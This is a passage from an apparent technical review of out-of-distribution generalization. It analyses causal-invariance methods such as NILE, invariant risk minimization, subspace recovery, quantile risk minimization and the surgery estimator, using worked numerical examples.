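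When all interventions preserve confounding, the minimax predictor for one model can be wrong for another that fits the same data. For this case, Christiansen and colleagues prove a bound of $12\delta^2K^2 + 32\delta K\sqrt V$ for an exact minimax solution. With $K=V=1$, the bound is 3.32 for $\delta=0.1$ and 44 for $\delta=1$. Even 3.32 is more than three times the noise variance, so we learn little from it about how well the predictor will do. They leave open how far these bounds could be tightened.

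The first bound also depends on the number of covariates. If 100 covariates each exceed a box-shaped support by 0.1, the distance to the support is $0.1\sqrt{100}=1$, and the bound rises from 0.44 to 8. The limit $K$ is also an assumption about the region without data, since a function that changes slowly in the training range can become steep just outside it.

### NILE, a method that extrapolates linearly

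Christiansen and colleagues base an estimator called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) on the straight-line assumption. It uses one covariate $X$ and one instrument $A$, as in instrumental-variables regression. Within the observed range of $X$, NILE models $f$ as a weighted sum of splines, which are smooth functions made of polynomial pieces. Outside that range, it extends $f$ as a straight line.

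If there are $k$ splines, there are $k$ weights to identify, which requires at least $k$ instruments. NILE creates them by applying a second set of $k$ splines to $A$. It then minimises the sum of three quantities:

1. the squared prediction error;
2. $\lambda$ times the squared part of the error that the transformed instrument explains;
3. a penalty on the curvature of $f$.

Apart from the penalties for smoothness, this is the anchor regression objective with $\lambda = \gamma-1$, so $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary regression.

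NILE chooses the smallest $\lambda$ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relationship between the errors and $A$. This rule comes from PULSE, an estimator for linear models. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, reports that PULSE had a lower mean squared error than competing estimators in some simulations with a weak instrument.

As the sample grows, NILE's worst-case risk converges to the lowest achievable if at least one intervention removes confounding, the true $f$ belongs to the assumed class and the instrument is informative enough. The proof covers a version in which the range, splines and smoothness penalties are fixed, but the practical version chooses these from the data.

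The simulations used samples of 200 records from

$$X := \alpha_A A + \alpha_H H + \alpha_\varepsilon\varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $A$, $H$ and the noises are uniform between $-1$ and 1. For each setting, Christiansen and colleagues drew 100 random functions $f$ and measured the worst-case risk over interventions that set $X$ to any value between $-x$ and $x$, with $x$ up to 2. The lowest achievable worst-case risk is the variance of $0.3H+0.2\varepsilon_Y$, which is 0.043. In the setting with $\alpha_A^2=\tfrac13$ and $\alpha_H^2=\tfrac23$, the support of $X$ ends at 1.39, so the strongest interventions go well beyond it.

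Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE, using 50 splines, with ordinary regression that had the same straight-line continuation and with NPREGIV, an instrumental-variables method that makes no assumption about the shape of $f$ outside the data. Without confounding, the average $\lambda$ was 0.015, and NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression. At two increasing levels of confounding, the average $\lambda$ rose to 2.4 and then 5.1, and ordinary regression became more biased. NPREGIV was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse under strong interventions. NILE also outperformed ordinary regression when confounding was strong, although both continue as straight lines. NILE corrects for the confounding, but it also raises its curvature penalty as $\lambda$ grows, and the researchers suspect that the extra smoothness helps it extrapolate.

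These tests favour NILE, because every $f$ was linear beyond the 5% and 95% quantiles of $X$. In a further experiment, Christiansen and colleagues added curvature of up to 4 in both tails. NILE generalised less well as the curvature grew, although they report that extrapolating linearly remained beneficial even under strong violations of linearity. A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. The largest of 200 values of $X$ in that experiment is typically about 1.37. If a line follows $f$ perfectly up to that point and $f$ then curves at the maximum rate, the line misses by 0.79 at $x=2$. The risk there is 0.66, about 15 times the lowest achievable.

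The method is also hard to extend beyond one covariate. Christiansen and colleagues describe a version with multivariate splines, but note that it is computationally burdensome even in low dimensions.

### Distance to the nearest training environment

Other guarantees measure how far a whole environment is from the training environments, instead of how far a covariate value is from the support. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method that learns a representation of the covariates while choosing among three candidate causal structures. Their generalization theorem has the form

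$$R_{test}(\hat f) \;\le\; \max_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}} \hat R_e(\hat f) \;+\; L\cdot d(e_{test},\mathcal E_{tr}) \;+\; \xi_n.$$

Here $\hat R_e$ is the average loss on the training records from $e$, and $L$ limits how fast the prediction changes with the representation. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the causal kernels of the test environment and those of the closest training environment. Causal kernels are conditional distributions that describe how the system behaves given some of its variables. The term $\xi_n$ contains the estimation error and a penalty if the representation violates the chosen invariance. Apart from $\xi_n$, the theorem bounds the coverage gap by $L\cdot d$.

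The theorem's assumptions include faithfulness, meaning the data have only the conditional independences that the causal structure implies, and regularity conditions on the statistical tests and the representation. None of the assumptions requires the test covariates to lie in the training support, so the distance has to account for everything new about the test environment.

None of them limits the loss either, which matters for squared error. The difference between kernels is commonly measured by their effect on functions bounded by 1, and this measure can never exceed 2. For the predictor $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$, with the covariates as the representation, $L$ is 0.71 and the distance term is at most 1.4. Yet a shift of $X_2$ with $s^2=100$ raises this predictor's risk from 0.5 to 25.5. A bound of this form therefore needs either a limit on the loss or a distance that grows with the size of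 the shift.

The distance term can also rank predictors in the wrong order. The causal predictor $X_1$ has $L=1$, so its distance term is larger than that of $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ for any shift of $X_2$, although its own risk does not change. A change in the distribution of $X_1$ also increases the distance but does not change the risk of any $f_b$.

One also cannot compute the distance before the test environment exists, because its definition uses that environment's causal kernels. Covariates collected there without outcomes are not enough. After a shift of $X_2$, these covariates have the same distribution in both of the earlier models, whether $X_2$ is an effect or a cause of $Y$. Any valid bound based on them must therefore allow for the larger of the two rises in risk, which is 25 for the predictor $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ at $s^2=100$.

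In their experiments, Behnam and Wang also used test data, choosing the weight of the invariance penalty by accuracy on the test domain. On a version of Coloured MNIST with the colours mostly reversed, their method was 45.2% accurate, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training. Both are below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

Without data from the new environment, an analyst can measure the distances between the training environments and assume that the new one will be no farther from them than they are from each other. This is an assumption about coverage, much like the choice of $\gamma$ in anchor regression. If the training environments have $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$, the analyst cannot tell from the distance between them whether the next will have $s^2=4$ or $s^2=99$.

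## How many training environments are enough?

Training environments with $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$ show that the relationship between $X_2$ and $Y$ is unstable, but not how strong the next shift of $X_2$ will be. An analyst who therefore ignores $X_2$ no longer needs to know the strength of future shifts. Several methods detect such unstable relationships automatically. Depending on their assumptions, some need only two environments and others need more environments than there are unstable features.

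### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for stable information even when no single covariate is stable, as with the pixels of an image. It divides a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the covariates into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" even when the outcome is a number.) The classifier must have the lowest possible risk on these features in every training environment at once. Among all pairs that meet this requirement, IRM selects the one with the lowest total training risk:

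$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for all } e\in\mathcal E_{tr}.$$

For squared loss, the requirement means that the mean of $Y$ given the features is the same in every training environment, at all feature values that the environments share.

Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem hard to solve. In the practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier merely multiplies it by the number $w=1$. If a slightly different number would lower the risk in some environment, the derivative of that risk with respect to $w$ is not zero. IRMv1 penalises the square of this derivative:

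$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal E_{tr}}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the three-variable model, consider a linear predictor with weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. Half the derivative is

$$\mathbb E_e\big[(f(X)-Y)f(X)\big]=(a_1+a_2)(a_1+a_2-1)+a_2(a_2-1)+a_2^2(1+s^2).$$

Its values at $s^2=0$ and $s^2=3$ differ by $3a_2^2$, so both can be zero only if $a_2=0$. Setting $a_2=0$ leaves $a_1(a_1-1)=0$, so the only invariant linear predictors are the constant 0, with a risk of 2, and the causal predictor, with a risk of 1. IRM selects the causal predictor because its risk is lower, whereas group DRO would choose $b=0.2$ from the same two environments.

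### General position

For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues give a condition under which invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. Suppose there are $d$ covariates, possibly mixtures of the underlying causes and effects, and $\Phi$ has rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent features. The training environments lie in "linear general position" if there are more than $d-r+d/r$ of them and they are diverse enough that, at any linear predictor other than the truly invariant one, the gradients of the training risks span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

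The proof assumes that $w$ is optimal on the features in every environment. Each risk then has zero gradient along the directions that $\Phi$ keeps, so all the gradients lie in the $(d-r)$-dimensional space that $\Phi$ discards. A predictor whose gradients span more than $d-r$ dimensions cannot meet this requirement, which leaves only the truly invariant predictor.

With 100 covariates, the threshold is 199 environments for a representation with one feature, 100 for ten features and 52 for fifty. A representation that keeps more information therefore needs fewer environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable model, it requires more than three environments to recover the causal predictor, but two were enough in the calculation above. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that two were often enough in their experiments.

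The diversity of the training environments matters as well as their number. If they differ only in the variance of $X_1$, the gradient at $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ is zero in all of them, so even infinitely many such environments violate the condition. The covariance matrices that violate it form a set of measure zero, but violations need not be rare in practice, because many mechanisms stay the same from one environment to the next.

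### Why each environment removes one spurious direction

Give $Y$ two effects, and let their dependence on $Y$ vary between environments:

$$X_2:=\theta_2Y+N_2,\qquad X_3:=\theta_3Y+N_3.$$

All noise terms have variance 1. Suppose the coefficients $(\theta_2,\theta_3)$ are $(2,0)$ in one training environment and $(0,2)$ in the other. Each effect is unstable, since it is informative in one environment and pure noise in the other. But their average is $U=\tfrac12(X_2+X_3)=Y+\tfrac12(N_2+N_3)$ in both, so a representation that contains $U$ passes the invariance requirement. This relationship between $U$ and $Y$ can still change in a new environment. With coefficients $(-2,0)$, for example, $U=-Y+\tfrac12(N_2+N_3)$.

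| Predictor | Risk in both training environments | Risk at $(-2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\tfrac13X_1+\tfrac23U$ | 0.33 | 4.78 |
| $0.8\,U$ | 0.40 | 6.80 |

The two predictors that rely on $U$ meet IRM's requirement and have lower training risks than the causal predictor, so IRM does not select the causal predictor.

With $k$ effects, a weighted sum with weights $p$ depends on $Y$ through the coefficient $p^\top\theta_e$. The sum looks stable if this coefficient is the same in all $E$ training environments, which amounts to $E-1$ equations for the $k$ weights:

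$$p^\top(\theta_e-\theta_1)=0,\qquad e=2,\dots,E.$$

If the environments are in general position, each new one removes one dimension of solutions, leaving $k+1-E$. Misleading combinations disappear once $E\ge k+1$. In the example, adding $(-2,0)$ as a third training environment would have been enough.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the corresponding result for classification. In its model, a label of $+1$ or $-1$ determines the means of two groups of Gaussian features, invariant and environmental. Given the label, the means and variances of the $d_e$ environmental features change between environments, while those of the invariant features stay the same. The analyst observes a linear mixture of both groups and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

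If $E>d_e$, every linear representation that meets IRM's requirement and has a nonzero classifier ignores the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation keeps $d_e+1-E$ environmental dimensions, meets the requirement and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. IRM's solution is therefore the best invariant predictor if and only if $E>d_e$. With ten invariant and 90 environmental features, the threshold is 91 environments, compared with just over 100 under the earlier condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when there are too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet the requirement and make fewer errors than the best invariant predictor wherever those features are informative enough. The predictor $0.8\,U$ does both here.

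### Nonlinear representations

The counting argument fails when $\Phi$ can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around each training environment's typical environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's records. They then construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The classifier on top is the one that ordinary training would produce.

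On the training data this predictor is almost identical to the best invariant one, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, a typical record lies about 10 units from its own environment's mean, and one can choose the balls so that at most about four records in a million fall outside. Suppose there are ten training environments, and a new environment's mean is at least 44 units from every training mean and from each one's mirror image. The predictor then matches the ordinarily trained classifier on at least 99.95% of the new records. It misclassifies more than 97% of them if the environmental features also reverse their relationship with the label strongly enough and the ordinary classifier was reasonably good in every training environment.

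This existence result shows that a predictor can have a near-zero penalty and still fail completely, but not that training a neural network would find this one. Still, it undermines the hope that each environment removes one degree of freedom from a nonlinear representation. Arjovsky and colleagues had already reported that they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including the variance penalty of risk extrapolation.

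### A penalty that more environments do not repair

Even when two environments are enough for exact IRM, the practical penalty can select the wrong predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this with a two-bit version of Coloured MNIST. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit differs from $Y$ with probability 0.1 in every environment, and the colour bit differs from $Y$ with a probability $\beta$ that varies between environments. The training environments have $\beta=0.2$ and $\beta=0.25$.

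Consider predictors that output $a$ if both bits are $+1$, $b$ if shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, and the negatives of these numbers for the opposite bits. Half the derivative in the penalty is then

$$\big[0.9a^2+0.1b^2-0.9a+0.1b\big]+\beta\,(b-a)\big[0.8(a+b)-1\big].$$

This is a straight line in $\beta$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta$, it is zero at all of them, and further environments rule out no more solutions. One way to satisfy the equation is to ignore colour by setting $a=b$, which gives $a=b=0$ or $a=b=0.8$. The other is $a+b=1.25$, which gives $a=0.96$ and $b=0.29$, or the reverse. These last two solutions use colour but still satisfy the equation because the derivative averages over all inputs, so predictions that are too confident for some inputs can offset predictions that are too cautious for others.

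| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Risk at $\beta=0.2$ | Risk at $\beta=0.25$ | Risk at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

IRMv1 selects the predictor with the lowest training risk among its four solutions. That predictor relies more heavily on colour than the one from ordinary training, and it does worse when the colours are mostly reversed. Adding any number of training environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 doesn't change the choice. In experiments with neural networks on images, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss in this setting, so the disadvantage was smaller than calculated.

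Exact IRM has a different weakness, because a problem can have more than one invariant predictor. In another example from the same paper, $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are both invariant, and the training environments are diverse enough to exclude every other useful predictor. The second predictor has the lower risk in every training environment but the higher worst-case risk, because the spread of $X_2$ changes. Invariance fixes the relationship between the features and the outcome, but not how informative the features are in a new environment.

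The paper also examines when two environments can represent a whole family. Suppose a vector of parameters determines each environment's distribution. If the distribution is only required to change continuously with the parameters, even infinitely many training environments from one region may not reveal which predictors are invariant elsewhere, because the distribution may change in a new way outside that region. If the distribution depends analytically on the parameters, its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. For covariates and outcomes with finitely many values, almost any two environments then have the same exactly invariant predictors as the whole family. "Almost any" can again exclude pairs that agree exactly in one parameter, such as the variance of a shift that has not yet occurred. For the practical penalty, the theorem requires training environments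 that fill a region of positive volume.

### Using covariances as well as means

In the counting argument, each environment contributes one vector, $\theta_e$. Other methods extract more from each environment. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the classification model above. Its first method, ISR-Mean, averages the covariates of the positive records in each environment. These averages differ between environments only because of the spurious features (the paper's term for environmental features), so the differences lie in the spurious subspace. With $d_s$ spurious dimensions, $d_s+1$ environments are enough to span this subspace, the same number as for IRM. But the calculation is a principal component analysis, which has no misleading local solutions.

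*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) uses information from every class to reduce the number of environments needed to about $d_s/k+1$ for $k$ classes. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. For regression, the method still needs $d_s+1$.

ISR-Cov, the second method of Wang and colleagues, compares covariance matrices and needs only two environments. If the variance of the spurious features is $\sigma_1^2$ in one and $\sigma_2^2$ in the other, the difference between the covariance matrices of the positive records is

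$$(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

where the columns of $B$ describe how the spurious features enter the covariates. This one matrix reveals all the spurious directions at once. In exchange, the analyst must assume that the variance changes in every spurious direction. In the example with coefficients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the noise variances never change, the covariances given $Y$ are identical, and the method learns nothing. If the variance changed for $X_2$ but not for $X_3$, the method would treat $X_3$ as invariant.

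Simulations with five invariant and five spurious features agreed with the theory. ISR-Cov matched the best invariant predictor with two or more environments when the variances differed, and ISR-Mean matched it with more than five environments. Wang and colleagues also applied both methods to features from trained neural networks, where any of the assumptions may fail. On the waterbird task, with the two backgrounds as environments, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% after ordinary training to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. With features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, it rose from 53.0% to 71.8% with ISR-Mean but only to 55.8% with ISR-Cov. ISR-Mean can identify only one spurious direction from two environments, so one direction may account for much of the problem in this task.

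*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) lies between these extremes. Its method looks for features whose covariance matrix given the label is the same across environments. The covariance matrix of the spurious features may differ in every environment. It consists of an arbitrary part, which an adversary may choose, and a random part $GG^\top$, where $G$ is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries.

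A rough count explains why this takes fewer environments. To find $r$ features among $d$ covariates, the analyst must determine about $rd$ numbers, and each environment supplies about $r^2$ equations, so roughly $d/r$ environments could suffice. Chen and colleagues do better by working in rounds, each of which uses a small new group of environments and keeps as many features as possible that match within the group. A spurious feature may match in one group by chance but is unlikely to match again in the next, because the random parts are independent. Each round therefore removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of rounds grows only with $\log d_s$. The number of environments grows at the same rate, up to smaller logarithmic factors.

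IRM and ordinary training do not benefit from this randomness. Chen and colleagues prove that, with at most $d_s$ environments and linearly independent means, a purely spurious feature can satisfy IRM's requirement. They also prove that a linear classifier with sufficiently high accuracy in all training environments is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means change sign. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy in a simulation with three invariant features, 32 spurious features and three to 15 environments. An even simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumptions, but Chen and colleagues describe it as extremely brittle because it relies on the exact form of the model.

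These matching methods all assume that the distribution of the invariant features given the outcome stays the same across environments, whereas the causal argument implies only that the distribution of the outcome given its causes is stable. If an intervention raises the variance of $X_1$ from 1 to 10, $X_1$ remains the direct cause of $Y$, but its distribution given $Y$ changes, so a matching method would discard it. Arjovsky and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that match feature distributions.

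### Selecting covariates instead of combinations

Two environments can also suffice if the causes are themselves among the covariates. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, minimise

$$\sum_e R_e(\beta)+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\neq0}\;\sum_e\Big(\mathbb E_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

The second term penalises any correlation between the prediction error and a covariate with a nonzero coefficient. The method can therefore avoid the penalty on a covariate by dropping that covariate.

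This objective excludes the combination on which IRM failed. The predictor $\tfrac13X_1+\tfrac23U$ is the same as $\tfrac13(X_1+X_2+X_3)$. Its error is uncorrelated with the sum $X_2+X_3$ in both environments, but it is correlated with each of the effects $X_2$ and $X_3$. The covariances are $\tfrac13$ with $X_2$ and $-\tfrac13$ with $X_3$ in the first environment, and the signs are reversed in the second. The objective is therefore $\tfrac23+\tfrac49\gamma$ for this predictor and 2 for the causal predictor, so the causal predictor has the lower value once $\gamma$ exceeds 3.

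Fan and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\gamma$, the causal coefficients are the unique solution if the environments differ enough. Specifically, for every set of covariates that includes one whose correlation with the outcome's noise does not average to zero across the environments, the best linear weights on that set must differ between at least two environments. The example satisfies this condition. For instance, when all three covariates are used, the best weights on $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0.4 and 0 in the first environment, and 0 and 0.4 in the second. Like general position, the condition fails if the training environments differ only in the variance of $X_1$. One environment is never enough, because any linear predictor that uses a spurious covariate is the exact conditional mean under some distribution that keeps the true causal coefficients.

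The method can use so few environments only if the causes appear as separate covariates. If the analyst had recorded $U$ and the difference $X_2-X_3$ instead of the two effects, the set $\{X_1,U\}$ would have the same best weights in both environments, and the method would no longer choose the causal predictor. The method therefore suits a table of named measurements better than an image. The outcome's noise must also be uncorrelated with the causes, which can fail if a hidden variable influences both. The indicator in the penalty turns the minimisation into a search over subsets of covariates. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) also approaches invariance through optimisation, and its problem is nonconvex.

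Fan and colleagues connect the coefficients directly to worst-case risk. They consider every distribution that preserves the causal conditional mean and in which neither the outcome's variance given its causes nor any covariate's mean square exceeds $\sigma^2$. Write $\beta^*$ for the causal coefficients, $p$ for the number of covariates and $\beta_{\text{sp}}$ for the coefficients on covariates that are not causes. The excess worst-case risk of a linear predictor then lies between

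$$\sigma^2\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2p^2\|\beta-\beta^*\|^2+2\sigma^2p\,\|\beta_{\text{sp}}\|.$$

Recovering the causal coefficients thus reduces the excess to zero for every environment in this class, including environments unlike any in training. The last term is proportional to the spurious weight rather than its square, so even a small weight on an effect can produce a large excess.

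### Environments as random draws

These theorems obtain a guarantee for all environments by assuming a particular model. An analyst who distrusts such models can treat the environments as independent random draws from a population, such as hospitals from a national register. Fix a predictor, and consider the fraction $\alpha$ of environments in which its risk is highest. The probability that $m$ draws all miss this fraction is

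$$(1-\alpha)^m.$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and ten environments, the probability that none of them is among the worst 5% is 60%. It first falls below 5% at 59 environments. Reaching that level takes 299 environments for the worst 1% and 2,995 for the worst 0.1%. In general, it takes about $3/\alpha$ environments, regardless of the number of covariates or the form of the model.

With 59 environments, the analyst can be 95% confident that the predictor's risk in a new environment from the same population exceeds the highest observed risk with probability at most 5%. This assumes that the data determine the risk in each environment accurately and that the analyst chose the predictor without using these environments. Training on all 59 invalidates the calculation, because the predictor may fit their peculiarities. If the analyst picks the best of 100 candidates, adding up the candidates' error probabilities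 raises the number of environments needed from 59 to 149.

No number of draws bounds the worst-case risk in this way. Suppose that $s^2=1$ in 99.9% of environments and $s^2=1{,}000{,}000$ in the rest. Ten draws have a 99% chance of containing only ordinary environments, and even 1,000 draws have a 37% chance. When they do, the weight $b=\tfrac13$ appears to have a risk of 0.67, but its worst-case risk is about 111,000. The statement about the worst 5% remains true, because the extreme environments make up only 0.1% of the population. Making them rarer would not change the supremum, which includes every possible environment, however improbable.

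### Minimising a quantile of the risk

If sampling can control only a quantile, one can make the quantile the objective. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose this approach. Quantile risk minimisation chooses the predictor that minimises

$$\inf\big\{t:\;\mathbb P_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge1-\alpha\big\},$$

the smallest number that the risk stays below or equals in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of environments. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, which has a clearer meaning than the radius of a ball of distributions.

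Suppose that $s^2$ in the three-variable model varies between environments according to an exponential distribution with mean 1. The risk increases with $s^2$ for every nonzero $b$, so each quantile of the risk is the risk at the same quantile of $s^2$. If $q$ is that quantile of $s^2$, the weight that minimizes this quantile of the risk is $1/(2+q)$.

| Fraction of environments covered | Largest $s^2$ covered | Best weight $b$ | Risk guaranteed for that fraction | Chance that ten draws contain no stronger shift |
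|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 60% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 99% |
| all | no limit | 0 | 1 | 100% |

As the fraction of environments covered approaches 100%, the solution approaches the causal predictor. Leaving out 5% of environments lowers the guaranteed risk from 1 to 0.80, but the risk in those environments has no upper limit.

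The table assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of $s^2$. With ten environments, the natural estimate of the 95% quantile is the highest observed risk, and minimising that estimate is group DRO. For a fixed predictor, the estimate is below the true quantile 60% of the time. A better estimate from the same data would need an assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the largest observation, such as the exponential form used here. This is extrapolation, like the choice of $\gamma$ in anchor regression.

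Random sampling is a strong assumption. The hospitals that share their data may have better equipment than the rest, and the environments after deployment may come from a later period. In the insurer example, customers change their behaviour because of the predictor, so the environments after its publication do not come from the population the insurer sampled.

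## Can knowledge of the causal graph replace missing environments?

We can discover that a relationship is unstable by sampling more environments or by knowing how the data arise. Suppose the training environments of the three-variable model differ only in $X_1$. An analyst who knows that $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and that an intervention could change $X_2$, can reject the predictor $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ without seeing $X_2$ shift.

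### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in 2011. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes, called selection nodes. An arrow from a selection node, like one from the environment node $E$, marks a mechanism that may change. Here, the change would be between the source environments, which supplied the data, and the target environment, where the predictor will be used.

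The environment node marks differences among all environments at once, while selection nodes can also record which mechanisms each source shares with the target. For example, one source hospital might use the same laboratory equipment as the target hospital, while another admits similar patients. A selection node may also point to the outcome, an arrow that was ruled out for the environment node.

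In the running example, both of these graphs fit the training data:

- $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, where $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$;
- $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$ together with $X_1 \to Y$, where $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$.

Suppose each graph also has selection arrows into $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, the target may have any mechanism for $X_2$, including one that adds shifts of unlimited variance, so $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ has infinite worst-case risk. The causal predictor $X_1$ keeps its risk of 1. If $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given both covariates cannot change, and $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$ has a risk of 0.5 in every possible target. An analyst who knows the direction of the arrow between $X_2$ and $Y$ can therefore choose between the two predictors.

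Selection arrows, like the arrows from $E$, do not limit how strong a shift can be. An analyst who knows that $X_2$ is an effect therefore still needs a limit on $s^2$ to justify any weight other than $b=0$. The diagram constrains the target distribution only through its missing arrows, so a diagram with selection arrows into every variable would allow almost any target distribution.

### The surgery estimator

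Hidden variables can leave no useful invariant set. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor wants to diagnose lung cancer $T$ from chest pain $C$ and aspirin use $A$. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and leads some doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescription policies vary between hospitals, so the causal diagram has a selection arrow into $A$.

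The only invariant set of predictors is the empty one. The probability of cancer given pain and aspirin is unstable because aspirin is a sign of smoking in some hospitals but not in others. If we leave out aspirin, the relationship between pain and cancer still changes with the prescription policy, because chest pain depends on aspirin.

The surgery estimator predicts from an interventional distribution instead. It treats the mutable variables, those with selection arrows, as if an intervention had set them to their observed values. In the graph, this removes all arrows into $A$. The resulting probability of cancer is

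$$P(T \mid C, \mathrm{do}(A)) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C \mid T, A),$$

and neither factor on the right depends on the prescription policy. Aspirin use no longer counts as evidence about smoking, but it still helps the doctor interpret the absence or presence of pain.

An invented example shows the difference. Half of all patients smoke, and the probability of cancer is 20% for smokers and 4% for others, or 12% overall. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. In the training hospital, all smokers and nobody else take aspirin. In a new hospital, only non-smokers take it.

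| Probability of cancer for a patient with pain who takes aspirin | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 50% | 14% |
| Ordinary predictor from the training hospital | 50% | 50% |
| Surgery estimator | 35% | 35% |

The surgery estimate matches the truth in neither hospital. It would be correct in a hospital that assigned aspirin at random.

In the running example, the surgery estimator matches the earlier analysis. If $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, setting it by intervention makes it uninformative about $Y$, and the estimator is the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$. If $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, the estimator is $\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)$.

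Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery estimator is minimax under squared loss in two cases. Both require the training distribution to determine the interventional distribution that uses all the remaining covariates. In the first case, this interventional distribution equals an ordinary conditional distribution. In the second, it does not depend on the values of the mutable variables. The aspirin example fits neither case. Outside these cases, the surgery estimator is the best of the relationships that transfer between any two environments without adjustment, but an unstable predictor might have a lower worst-case risk. The predictor for the measuring device was a surgery estimator, and its worst-case risk was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a constant.

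Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, later arranged stable distributions in a three-level hierarchy. Each level corresponds to a graph operation that disables the unstable arrows. Operations at higher levels do this more precisely and guarantee a lower worst-case error. They found that predictors based on interventional distributions generally do not attain the minimax risk.

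### When the surgery estimator cannot be computed

The factors $P(T)$ and $P(C\mid T,A)$ can both be estimated from the training hospital, but the factors an estimator needs cannot always be estimated from training data. Suppose $X_2$ affects $Y$ and a hidden variable influences both. The earlier line of models has this structure for most values of $c$. Every $c$ fits the training data, but the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ and $\mathrm{do}(X_2)$ is $(1-c)X_1+cX_2$, which depends on $c$. The surgery estimator therefore cannot be computed, even though the graph is fully known.

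Extra assumptions can restore it, such as linearity, which is not part of a selection diagram. If all mechanisms were linear and $X_1$ affected $Y$ only through $X_2$, then $c$ would have to be 1, because raising $X_1$ by one unit raises both $X_2$ and $Y$ by one unit in the training data.

Subbaswamy and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for a usable estimator. For every subset of the non-mutable covariates, it uses the existing ID algorithm to check whether the graph and the training distribution determine the corresponding interventional distribution. It also tries versions that intervene on the outcome, which can be easier to identify and cover the case of a selection arrow into the outcome. Among the distributions that pass, it returns the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. If none passes, it reports failure, and Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that no stable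 surgery estimator exists in that case. The number of subsets doubles with each additional covariate.

### Bounding the risk when the target is not identified

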